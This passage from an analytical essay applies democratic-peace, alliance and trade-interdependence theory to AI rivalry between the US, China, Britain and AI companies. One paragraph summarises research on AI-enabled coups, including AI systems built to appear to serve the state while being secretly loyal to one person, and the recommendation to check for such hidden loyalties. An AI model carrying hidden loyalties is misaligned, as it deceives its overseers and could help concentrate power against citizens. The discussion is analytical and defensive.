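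The effect does not appear everywhere. In early 2023, researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. The average effect was about half the size of the original. It was clear in Brazil, Germany, Israel, Japan and the United States, weaker in Nigeria and absent in India. Indian respondents expressed the least support for democratic norms, which may explain part of the difference. Experience of conflict with Pakistan, which has had elected governments for much of its history, may explain some of the rest. In another experiment, Chinese respondents made no clear distinction between democracies and other states once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force.

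Public opinion can prevent an attack only if leaders pay attention to it. Smetana and Vranka tested this with British parliamentarians and with American and British officials, and the results suggest that public preferences can affect how willing policymakers are to support using nuclear weapons. A leader may still expect to win the public over afterwards, especially if the strike is quick and appears to succeed.

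### Markets, borders and common enemies

Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) attributes the democratic peace to economic development and open markets. Rich states have less reason to conquer territory, because they can buy what they need more cheaply than they can seize it. Open financial markets also reveal a government's resolve. If it keeps making threats while investors take their money out of the country, its rivals learn that it is willing to accept economic losses to get what it wants. When Gartzke added measures of development, financial openness and shared interests to the usual statistical model, democracy no longer predicted peace.

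Allan Dafoe later argued that this result came from problems in the model, and that the effect of democracy returned when he corrected them. He then answered further challenges with Oneal and Russett in *The Democratic Peace*, which found that pairs of democracies had become more peaceful since 1816 as democracy spread, contrary to claims that the effect had weakened. Gartzke's argument may still be partly right, but it offers limited reassurance about AI. Export controls stop China from buying the most advanced American chips, so it has no inexpensive legal alternative to conquest or theft.

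Douglas Gibler suggests that peace comes before democracy. People who fear losing territory tend to support strong leaders and large armies, which can also suppress opponents at home. Once a country's borders are secure, democracy is more likely to take hold, and the dispute most likely to cause a war with its neighbours is already settled. Consistent with this, one study of neighbouring states found that three-quarters of the pairs had settled their border at least 35 years before both became democracies.

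Settled borders explain less about states that are far apart. Supporters and critics of Gibler's theory have reached some agreement that democracy seems to reduce conflict between distant states, and between neighbours whose border is already settled. The United States and China share no border, but the status of Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, is the kind of territorial dispute that Gibler regards as dangerous.

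In work published in 1995 and 1997, Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found no clear sign of the democratic peace before 1914, but a strong effect after 1945. They concluded that the Cold War had given most democracies a common enemy and therefore common interests. Rosato similarly suspected that American power kept the peace within the Western alliance. Democracies did not begin fighting each other when the Soviet Union collapsed, which counts against the Cold War explanation, though many of them kept their alliances with the United States.

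Imai and Lo's calculation is a problem for all three explanations if they are meant to replace democracy altogether. Many pairs of autocracies also have settled borders or a common enemy, far more than the 2% that the calculation allows. The explanations are more plausible as additional causes, and all three predict peace between the United States and Britain. The two countries are rich, have no serious territorial dispute and have long been allies, so nobody can tell how much of their peace is due to democracy.

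### Which autocracies are more dangerous

Autocracies do not all behave alike. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks, who co-ran the survey experiment, compared them by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader and whether that elite was mainly civilian or military.

| | Elite can remove the leader | Leader controls the elite |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly civilian | Machine, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin | Boss, such as Stalin |
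| Mainly military | Junta, such as Argentina in 1982 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

Weeks found that machines were no more likely than democracies to start militarised disputes, but the other three types were. In a machine, senior civilians can punish a leader for a foolish war, and they are less inclined than soldiers to see force as the natural solution. A boss or a strongman has less to fear from defeat, and his advisers may be afraid to tell him bad news. In earlier work, Weeks argued that some autocracies can also make believable threats, because foreign governments know that the elite might remove a leader who backed down.

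China looked much like a machine under Hu Jintao, from 2002 to 2012. He shared power with other senior party leaders and handed his posts to a successor. Xi Jinping has since had the limit on presidential terms abolished, begun a third term as party leader and removed many senior generals, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. These changes move China closer to a boss regime. Based on Weeks's evidence, this makes a dangerous decision more likely, although China has fought only border clashes since its war in 1979.

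The distinction matters for AI because, under a boss, one person's belief that an American project threatened China's survival could be enough for China to attack. In a machine, several leaders would have to be persuaded. Foreign governments would also find it harder to learn what a boss believed.

A sudden transition to democracy in China would not necessarily make the two countries safer from each other. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries in the early stages of democratisation can be unusually prone to war, particularly if their institutions are weak, because politicians compete for votes by appealing to nationalism.

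### Applying the theory to the three pairs

The theory predicts lasting peace between the United States and Britain, but American democracy has weakened. In 2024, before President Trump's second term, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, gave Britain 8.34 out of 10 for democracy, the United States 7.85 and China 2.11. In Bright Line Watch's surveys of American political scientists, the average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. In its 2026 report, V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, downgraded the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral one.

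A lower score does not make war with Britain likely. Another widely used data set, Polity, put the United States just below its threshold for democracy at the end of 2020, and nobody expected the two countries to fight. Which institutions weaken matters more than the overall score. If social accountability keeps the peace, pressure on journalists and civic groups should cause more concern than a quarrel between the president and Congress.

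Trump's demands for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, tested some of these restraints. In January 2026 his administration would not rule out taking the island by force, although Denmark is a democracy and a NATO ally. Polls found that very few Americans wanted to use force, members of Congress from both parties objected, and Trump then said he would not use force. European resistance and investors' unease may have influenced him as much as voters did. But the episode shows that an elected leader can threaten another democracy without first winning public support.

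The democratic peace does not protect the United States and China. They are a mixed pair with a wide political gap, the kind Oneal and Russett found more likely to have disputes. Most mixed pairs are at peace in any given year, so the theory does not predict that the two will fight, but it implies that they have to rely on other restraints, such as nuclear deterrence. American openness might help a little, because Chinese officials can follow debates in Congress and judge how much support a threat has. Americans have no comparable view of debates inside the Chinese leadership.

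Democratic peace theory does not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which have neither voters nor armies. The only parallel, a loose one, is that a chief executive may also need the support of many people to stay in the job. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff with that much influence could also refuse to help attack a competitor, though they would have less influence if AI could do their jobs.

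### When leaders need fewer people

Several mechanisms behind the democratic peace work because governments need their citizens to fight, pay taxes and carry out orders. Advanced AI could reduce that need.

| Restraint | What it depends on | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of war to voters | Citizens who fight and pay taxes | Machines fight, and AI companies provide most of the revenue |
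| Norms and trust | Voters who see the other country as a fellow democracy | Forged evidence and targeted propaganda make an ally look hostile |
| Open debate | Public knowledge of what the government is doing | Governments develop AI in secret or use it for covert sabotage |
| The need for broad support | Officials and soldiers who can refuse orders | AI systems do their work and obey the leader |

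When rivals expect to lose less from a war, the bargaining range narrows, so two overconfident rivals are more likely to fail to reach a settlement. Suppose each side puts its chance of winning at 0.6. The estimates add up to 1.2, so a deal is possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be at least 0.2 of the value of what they are disputing. If each side would lose 0.2, they can still settle. If robots replaced most of the soldiers and each side's loss fell to 0.05, no deal would satisfy both. The bargaining range also narrows if a country's losses stay the same but its leader no longer has to care about them.

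Governments already find it easier to use force when few of their own people are at risk. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya longer than the War Powers Resolution normally allows without approval from Congress, arguing that the law did not apply, partly because American forces faced little danger. Taxpayers were a weak restraint on war even before AI. The United States paid for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan largely by borrowing, and survey experiments by Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found that people support a war less if they have to pay a special tax for it.

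Robot soldiers would probably do less harm to peace between democracies than to peace in general. Tomz and Weeks found that voters were less willing to attack democracies because they seemed less threatening and attacking them seemed wrong, and neither reason depends on casualties. Even with robot soldiers, nuclear missiles could still kill millions of civilians in a war between the United States and China. The danger is greater at lower levels of escalation, where a leader might hope that sabotage or a limited strike would do voters no harm.

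Secrecy is a more direct threat to open debate. During the Second World War, most members of Congress voted money for the Manhattan Project without knowing about it, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A secret project to build superintelligence could likewise escape public debate until it was nearly complete. Foreign governments would lose the information that debate normally gives them, and an ally such as Britain might wonder why Washington had hidden the project from it.

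A country might not remain democratic once it has advanced AI, according to recent work on AI and concentrated power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. If AI provided all three, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody had planned to take power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to countries whose rulers can neglect the population because they live off oil revenue.

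The political scientist Jeff Colgan has found that oil-exporting states with revolutionary leaders are especially likely to start international disputes, and he thinks that oil money protects those leaders from punishment at home. But Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it became rich from oil, became neither autocratic nor aggressive. This suggests that whether such institutions come first could matter for AI as well.

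Power could also change hands suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people who tried to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers sometimes refused. A small group that controlled the most capable AI, such as a government or the leadership of an AI company, might not need that cooperation. It could also build systems that appeared to serve the state but were secretly loyal to one person. If such a group took over the United States, Britain would face an autocracy with a large lead in AI, and the democratic peace would no longer apply between the two countries.

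In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warning that fully autonomous weapons could remove the check that comes from needing human soldiers. He included AI companies among those who might misuse such power. The following month Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI agreed to supply the armed forces. A developer's objection to how a government uses its AI therefore has less effect if the government can turn to a competitor.

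Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments build rules against helping with coups into their AI systems, check the systems for hidden loyalties and give several institutions access to the most powerful ones. Congress and the courts could then use AI to scrutinise a president who was also using it. These measures are meant to protect democracy at home, but they would also help preserve the democratic checks that other democracies rely on when they decide that the United States is not a threat.

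## A shared external threat and peace within a bloc

Farber and Gowa attributed the peace among democracies after 1945 to a common enemy, the Soviet Union. If they were right, Britain and the United States might compete over AI without violence because both worry about China, even if American democracy weakened further. A common enemy could also keep autocracies from fighting each other, and perhaps even rival blocs if both came to fear AI itself.

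### How an enemy keeps allies together

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in the early twentieth century that conflict with outsiders draws a group together because quarrels among its members become too dangerous. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), Lewis Coser added that this happens only if the members already value the group and see the danger as a threat to all of them. Otherwise, an outside threat can break the group up. Coser also observed that a group may look for enemies, or exaggerate them, to preserve its unity.

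Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which isn't always the strongest. They judge the threat by a state's total power, how near it is, how well it could attack and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States, which was stronger than the Soviet Union but further away and less menacing. It also implies that an alliance will weaken if its members stop fearing the same state or start to fear each other more.

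In Fearon's model, an outside enemy increases what allies would lose by fighting each other. If two equally strong allies would each lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If there is also an even chance that an enemy would exploit their war and make each lose another 0.6, their expected losses rise to 0.4 each and the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9. When the enemy disappears, the range returns to between 0.4 and 0.6. Losing a common threat is therefore not enough to cause a war between rational allies, though it leaves less room for misjudgement.

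A leading power can also restrain its allies. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States withheld financial help for the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain depended on American money and protection, so Washington did not need to threaten force. No other member of the alliance had similar power over the United States.

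Joint defence also makes allied armies less able to attack each other. West Germany put its combat forces under NATO command and promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, which made its rearmament less frightening to France. AI could have a similar effect, since an allied army that relied on American AI models would find it hard to fight the United States.

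### Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe

In *Back to the Future* (1990), John Mearsheimer predicted that if the common threat disappeared and both superpowers withdrew their forces, Germany, France, Britain and their neighbours would begin to fear each other again, and major crises and wars would become more likely. He credited Europe's Cold War peace to nuclear weapons as well as to the balance between the superpowers, and he thought the safest course might be to help Germany acquire nuclear weapons in a controlled way.

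War returned to Europe in the former Yugoslavia, where it killed more than 100,000 people, and in Ukraine, where Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. But the states of Western Europe did not fight each other, even in the two decades when they had least to fear from Moscow. Germany did not build nuclear weapons, and the European Union took over more of its members' affairs.

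Mearsheimer's forecast depended on the superpowers leaving Europe, but the United States kept tens of thousands of troops there while NATO took in new members. In 2010 he argued that this American presence had kept Europe peaceful. His defence is reasonable, but it explains the peace by the leading power's presence rather than by a common enemy. The European record still counts against the idea that allies need a common enemy to stay at peace. It also suggests that Britain and the United States would not become dangerous to each other just because they worried less about China.

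### Do allies fight each other less?

Research by James Lee Ray put the rate of war between allies close to the rate for other states. Earlier, in 1981, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had found that allies fought each other more often than other states did, as Long, Nordstrom and Baek recount in *Allying for Peace* (2007). He thought that states might go to war when they expected an ally's policies to move away from their own.

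Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, helps to explain the disagreement. In a simple comparison of all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, he found that allied states were more likely to go to war with each other than unallied states. Once he took other factors into account, they were less likely to, and the lack of an alliance was the second most important risk factor for war, after a shared border.

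The reversal is possible because states often ally with their neighbours, and neighbours have more to fight about. Suppose an alliance halves the yearly risk of war between two states, from 10% to 5% for neighbours and from 1% to 0.5% for distant states. If 80 of 100 allied pairs are neighbours, the average risk for allied pairs is 4.1%. If only 20 of 100 unallied pairs are neighbours, their average risk is 2.8%. Allied pairs therefore look more prone to war, even though alliance has halved the risk for each of them.

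The word "alliance" also covers very different relationships. Of 648 alliances formed between 1816 and 2003, 17% committed their members only to not attacking each other. Enemies sometimes sign such pacts, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in 1939. The political scientist Patricia Weitsman uses the term "tethering" for allying with an adversary in order to manage it. She examined three cases from before the First World War, and tethering worked in two.

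Long and colleagues therefore compared the contents of the treaties. They followed 3,695 periods of alliance between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Only 135, fewer than 4%, ended with the allies using force against each other.

| Feature of the allied pair | Estimated change in the risk of fighting |
|---|---|
| Promises not to use force, help each other's enemies or interfere in domestic affairs | 75% lower with all three |
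| Peacetime military cooperation, a joint command and a shared defence body | 67% lower with all three |
| Both states are democracies | 63% lower |
| A standing commission to arbitrate their disputes | 3.7 times as high |
| A shared border | 6.9 times as high |

Arbitration commissions are associated with more fighting, but they probably don't cause wars. Long and colleagues suggest that states may create them when they already have serious quarrels that no organisation could settle. Treaties that set up permanent organisations were also associated with more fighting, which is hard to reconcile with Boehmer and colleagues' finding that strong security organisations reduce disputes.

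Allied armies that work together may keep the peace by learning each other's strength. Bearce, Flanagan and Floros found in *Alliances, Internal Information, and Military Conflict Among Member-States* (2006) that alliances reduced conflict mainly between members of similar strength, whose leaders would otherwise be least sure who would win. This effect would matter little between the United States and Britain, since neither doubts which is stronger. Long and colleagues found a more general benefit from military cooperation, and NATO has all three of the military features they measured. Cooperation between armies would reveal less about allies' AI, because private companies build the most capable models.

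None of these studies measures how much a common enemy contributes to peace between allies. Long and colleagues found that states facing a larger external threat were more likely to form an alliance, but they did not include that threat when estimating how long the allies then stayed at peace. Historical cases are a better guide on this point, although there are few of them and several explanations often fit the same case.

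### Comparing the cases

| Case | Common threat | Shared institutions | Governments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, 1949–1991 | Strong, from the Soviet Union | NATO and the European Community | Mostly democracies | No war among its main powers |
| Western Europe after 1991 | Weak until Russia attacked Ukraine | NATO and the European Union | Democracies | No war among its main powers |
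| Greece and Turkey | Strong until 1991 | NATO | Elected and military governments at different times | Fighting on Cyprus in 1974, armed crises later |
| Soviet Union and Hungary, 1956 | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Communist, though Hungary had promised free elections | Soviet invasion |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | United States | A 1950 alliance treaty that neither side still relied on | Communist | Border fighting |
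| United States and Denmark, 2026 | Russia and China | NATO | Democracies | Threats, then an agreement |

Western Europe during the Cold War cannot show which explanation for peace is right, because the external threat, the institutions and the types of government all made peace more likely. The years after 1991 are more useful evidence because only the threat faded, and peace lasted. This supports explanations based on institutions, democracy or American leadership, but does not show which mattered most.

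Greece and Turkey joined NATO in 1952 and both feared the Soviet Union, but they quarrelled over Cyprus, which had Greek and Turkish communities. In 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey that NATO might not defend it if an invasion of Cyprus brought in the Soviet Union, and Turkey called off its invasion. In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup on the island, and Turkey invaded. Turkish troops fought the small Greek force stationed there, and Greece left NATO's military command for six years.

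The case shows that a common enemy and a shared alliance may not be enough to keep the peace, and that the leading power's influence has limits. Ronald Krebs has argued that NATO may even have made the quarrel worse, because it protected both countries from the Soviet Union and so let them concentrate on each other. It also gave them better weapons and another forum in which to argue. The case partly supports democratic peace theory, since the Greek dictatorship helped start the 1974 crisis. But Turkey's elected government launched a second offensive after that dictatorship had fallen.

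In Hungary, the external threat made the leading power more violent. Imre Nagy's government announced on 1 November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet leaders feared losing the country to the West and invaded three days later, and about 2,500 Hungarians died. In 1966, France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American forces to leave, which they did after the United States protested. The cases differ because France remained in the alliance, but both superpowers faced a powerful enemy, and only the Soviet Union used force to control an ally. The contrast favours regime type as an explanation. It also favours Coser's condition about how members see the danger, since many Hungarians feared Moscow more than NATO.

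The Sino-Soviet case is the clearest evidence against relying on a common enemy. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, while the United States was at war in Vietnam and both communist powers were arming North Vietnam. Walt's theory can explain the fighting, because the Soviet Union had a long border with China and had become a more immediate danger to it than the United States. China then improved its relations with the United States, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The case provides little evidence about institutions, since the two countries had no working ones between them by then.

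### The dispute over Greenland

Greenland governs most of its own affairs, but Denmark is responsible for its defence. President Trump first proposed an American takeover in 2019. In January 2026 he claimed that Russia or China would take the island if the United States did not, according to GBH (2026). He was using the threat from the bloc's common enemies to justify taking territory from one of its members, and he urged NATO to help him get it. Fortune (2026) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, tried to keep his distance from the dispute.

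American and Danish ministers met in Washington on 14 January and agreed only to form a working group. Denmark's foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, said afterwards that Trump had a "wish of conquering" Greenland (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Denmark sent more forces to Greenland and Germany sent reconnaissance troops. *What's next for Greenland?* (Moulson, 2026) describes further European deployments. These forces could not have stopped an American invasion, but they would have made one far more damaging politically, because American soldiers might have had to fight troops from several allied countries.

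Trump threatened tariffs against eight European countries, including Britain, then dropped the threat and announced a "framework of a future deal". Talks began on 28 January, and Denmark looked for a way to meet American security concerns without giving up Greenland, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Denmark Start Talks Over Greenland Deal to Assuage Trump* (2026). Four months after the working group was created, Greenland's foreign minister said that nobody had changed position, ArcticToday reports. The diplomats kept working on the wording and waited for a good moment to show it to Trump, according to The Irish Times' *Trump once vowed to ‘own’ Greenland. He settled for something far less* (2026).

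Trump and the leaders of Denmark and Greenland signed the agreement in New York on 22 September. It makes more American bases possible but leaves the island under Danish control, and it would still apply if Greenland became independent. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, as Brooks, Dazio and Manenkov (2026) report in *Greenland approves security deal with Denmark and U.S*. The Danish parliament approved it later that month by 109 votes to none, according to TRT Haber's *Danimarka parlamentosu Trump ile yapılan Grönland anlaşmasını oy birliğiyle onayladı*. The agreement does not need a US Senate vote and takes effect when Denmark notifies Washington that its procedures are complete.

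The settlement is a compromise over something Trump had described as all or nothing. The United States gets a larger military role, including permission to install parts of its planned Golden Dome missile defence system, and Denmark keeps sovereignty over Greenland. The United States could probably have had much of this without the threats. The Republican senator Mitch McConnell said in January that Denmark and Greenland were "ready and willing" to meet American security demands, according to The Irish Times' *Denmark to expand military presence in Greenland as White House talks end* (2026). Some experts told TRT Haber that the deal adds little military access. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist in Copenhagen, expects the deal to be only a beginning, because Washington can now ask for more influence over security decisions and the mining of strategic resources.

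This case does not distinguish between the explanations either. Fear of Russia gave both sides a reason to want American forces in the Arctic, but NATO membership, public opinion and European resistance also favoured a peaceful outcome. The case does show how a leading power can use a common threat to make demands of an ally. An American government that believed it was in a decisive race with China might make similar demands for an ally's minerals, electricity or chipmaking machines. The ally would find it hard to refuse if it depended on the United States for protection from China.

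### How blocs can spread a war

Peace within a bloc can worsen relations with outsiders. In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman studied the major powers from 1816 to 1965 and separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, but war was more likely when alliances clustered into two camps. These are correlations, and states may form tighter camps because they already expect a war.

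Fear of China could have a similar effect on AI policy. It gives Anthropic and OpenAI a common interest in stopping Chinese developers from distilling their models, and it gives Britain a reason to stay close to the United States. It also makes any slowdown in AI development seem to help China. China's leaders may see close cooperation between American companies, the US government and its allies as preparation for an attack.

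Alliances can also bring great powers into other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how wars involving weaker states, rebels or proxies (groups or governments that fight with a stronger state's support) might lead to a war between great powers. The paper multiplies four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers back opposing sides, how often this creates serious pressure to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to relieve that pressure.

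They do not put numbers on these quantities, but an example shows why the last one matters. Suppose there are ten smaller wars in a decade, great powers take opposite sides in 30% of them, and 20% of those cases become dangerous. If diplomats defuse 95% of the dangerous cases, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.03 a decade. If they defuse only 85%, it triples to 0.09 with the same number of smaller wars.

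Several current disputes could follow this path. Chinese ships confront Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have rival great-power partners. At least six outside states have supplied the sides in Sudan's civil war. An attack by a Chinese-backed group on a data centre in a US-allied country could also start such a crisis. Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered the attack, and Washington's reputation among its other allies would be at stake.

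The main objection comes from the Cold War, when dozens of proxy wars led to no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Proxies let both superpowers pursue limited aims and deny responsibility, which may have made restraint easier. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it because they had hours to decide, could talk to each other and recognised certain nuclear limits. They also cite Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defend an ally. In 41% of those cases, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

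The clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if 40 proxy wars had each had a 5% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would have been about a 13% chance that none did. And the record looks clean only for the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the Correlates of War project, whose data many researchers use, counts China as a major power from 1950. By that standard, the Korean War was a regional war that became a great-power war between the two countries that now lead in AI.

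AI could make such wars harder to contain. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, or forged videos might mislead leaders in a crisis. But better warning systems could help prevent misjudgements. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk from proxy wars, though perhaps only slightly. Their judgement assumes that capable AI spreads to weaker states and armed groups. Other scholars doubt that alliances often drag great powers into wars. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, found almost no clear case of a state fighting only because an ally had trapped it into war.

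### Dangerous AI as a common enemy

In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that if the world faced an alien threat, its differences would quickly vanish. Some people hope that dangerous AI could have this effect on Washington and Beijing. The best evidence so far that it could is their reaction to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release and whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in the spring of 2026.

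Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that shared alarm over Mythos had led the two governments to discuss reviving talks on an emergency AI channel. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said Trump's team had shown little interest in such talks during the transition, but that this had changed within weeks. The timing supports the claim, as does the governments' later announcement of a dialogue and an incident channel.

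Other explanations are possible. Trump was about to visit Beijing anyway, and both governments wanted results from the summit. By the time they announced the channel in September, American agents had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations, so Mythos was no longer the only cause for concern. The account of what prompted the May talks also comes from officials who had an interest in presenting the two governments as responsible.

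More importantly, the two sides may have been alarmed by different things. American officials could worry that criminals or foreign spies would get a model like Mythos, while Chinese officials also worried that an American company already had it. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks for the State Department, said that some Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". A government can enter talks because it fears falling behind and still not regard the other side as an ally.

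Dangerous AI differs from Reagan's aliens because the rivals build it themselves, and the abilities that make it dangerous also make it valuable. Smallpox posed a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated the disease in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union was secretly developing the virus as a weapon.

Each side may also discount the danger. Four participants in the 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on a technology. Many of them also expect AI to matter mainly through its uses in industry, so they see less reason to worry about losing control of superintelligence. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank,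 saw almost no support among American policymakers in May for formal talks on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

A calculation shows how these beliefs can prevent an agreement. Suppose a government puts the chance of AI escaping human control at r, and would lose 100 if that happened and 50 if its rival came to dominate it. An agreement to slow down would halve the chance of losing control, but there is a 20% chance that the rival would cheat and become dominant. The agreement would then reduce the government's expected loss from AI escaping by 50r and add an expected loss of 10 from cheating, so it is worth signing only if r is above 20%. If American leaders put r at 30% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China would refuse to sign, although the same systems endanger both countries. If inspections reduced the chance of successful cheating to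 2%, the threshold would fall to 2% and both would sign. The calculation leaves out the chance that the rival would win an open race. Including it would make an agreement more attractive.

A clear and immediate shared danger doesn't always bring rivals together. The coronavirus killed people in both the United States and China from 2020, and their governments spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it. After a serious AI accident, Chinese leaders would probably blame the American companies that were racing ahead, while American leaders might argue that an accident in China would have been worse.

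The United States and China have a better chance of cooperating against dangers that neither controls. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to plan attacks or make biological weapons. Kempkey and colleagues think that more capable AI agents are likely to make terrorist attacks more frequent and more successful, though practical obstacles would limit the damage. Neither country would have to give up any lead in AI to cooperate against terrorists. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so Washington may still see China as adding to the threat.

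## Trade, chips and the cost of a break

The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little during the Cold War, so neither had much commerce to lose by fighting. The United States and China traded more than $500 billion in goods in 2024, and both countries' AI industries rely on machines and materials from abroad. Writers since Kant have hoped that the fear of losing such trade would keep nations at peace.

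### When trade restrains and when it doesn't

In Fearon's model, trade widens the bargaining range just as a common enemy does. If war would make two equally strong rivals each lose 0.1 of the prize's value from the fighting and another 0.1 from lost trade, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of from 0.4 to 0.6. If only B depends on the trade and would lose 0.2 from a break, the range is just as wide but runs from 0.4 to 0.8, so A can demand more. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that a state may be more willing to escalate if its enemy has more to lose, so the overall effect of trade on war may be unclear.

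The evidence that trade prevents conflict is mixed. Oneal and Russett found fewer militarised disputes between states that traded more, but this may be because friendly states trade more, and Katherine Barbieri found only limited support for the idea. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. Both let some of that trade continue through indirect channels at the start of the war, when they expected it to be short.

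The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks that expected trade matters more than present trade in whether states go to war. Copeland (1996) points out in *Economic Interdependence and War* that Germany and Japan depended more on trade in the 1920s than a decade later, but sought war only in the late 1930s. A state that expects to go on trading has a strong reason for peace, while one that expects its partners to cut it off may attack preventively, before the loss weakens it.

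Copeland explains trade dependence with an example in his reply to reviewers in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). A country produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. Because it has specialised, its output falls to 85 if its partner later cuts it off. Its dependence is therefore 25 units, the difference between 110 and 85.

Suppose this country could go to war to seize what it needs and end up with 95 units, and let t be the chance that trade continues. Peace is worth 85 + 25t on average, so the country fights if t is below 0.4. Now suppose it depended more on trade, and would have 120 units if trade continued and 75 if it were cut off. Peace would then be worth 75 + 45t. When t is 0.9, this raises the value of peace from 107.5 to 115.5, but when t is 0.2, it lowers it from 90 to 84. Deeper trade therefore makes peace more attractive to a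 state that is confident trade will continue, and less attractive to a state that expects to be cut off.

Japan in 1941 is the best-known case. After the United States stopped selling it oil, Japan's government tried three rounds of diplomacy before choosing war in late November. Its leaders thought Japan might eventually recover from the embargo, but by then the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union would have pulled further ahead. Copeland argues that President Roosevelt kept the embargo because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which needed its forces against Germany. Restoring trade might therefore have prevented Japan's war with the United States but led to one with the Soviet Union.

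Copeland claims that 86.7% of his cases support his theory. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, objects that Copeland studied only wars, crises and the years leading up to them. This leaves out relationships in which trade may have helped keep the peace, such as that between the United States and Britain after their dispute over Venezuela. Monteiro and Debs add that Copeland does not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system, which makes it easy to decide after a war that the attacker must have been pessimistic.

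Anthropic has little reason to worry about losing the chips it gets from Google, because the supply is under contract, but no court can make a foreign government keep to its trade policy.

### Who supplies whom

An AI chip depends on work in several countries, and some stages have only one or two important suppliers. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) calls these stages chokepoints and argues that they deter war better than large volumes of ordinary trade. Russia found other buyers for its oil after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but a country that lost access to ASML's machines could not buy them from anyone else.

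| What AI needs | Main source |
|---|---|
| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence in the United States, Siemens in Germany |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with German optics and lasers |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used with those machines | Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan |
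| Refined rare earths for magnets | China, 91% in 2024 |
| Low-purity gallium | China, 99% in 2025 |
| Natural graphite | China, about 80% in 2025 |

The rare-earth figure comes from the International Energy Agency, as reported in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) gives the US Geological Survey's estimates for gallium and graphite.

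Each side can therefore hurt the other, and neither can quickly end its dependence. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030. New rare earth supplies from outside China will take years to arrive, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025). For now the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%, though the Federal Reserve considers these figures uncertain.

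### What a war over Taiwan would destroy

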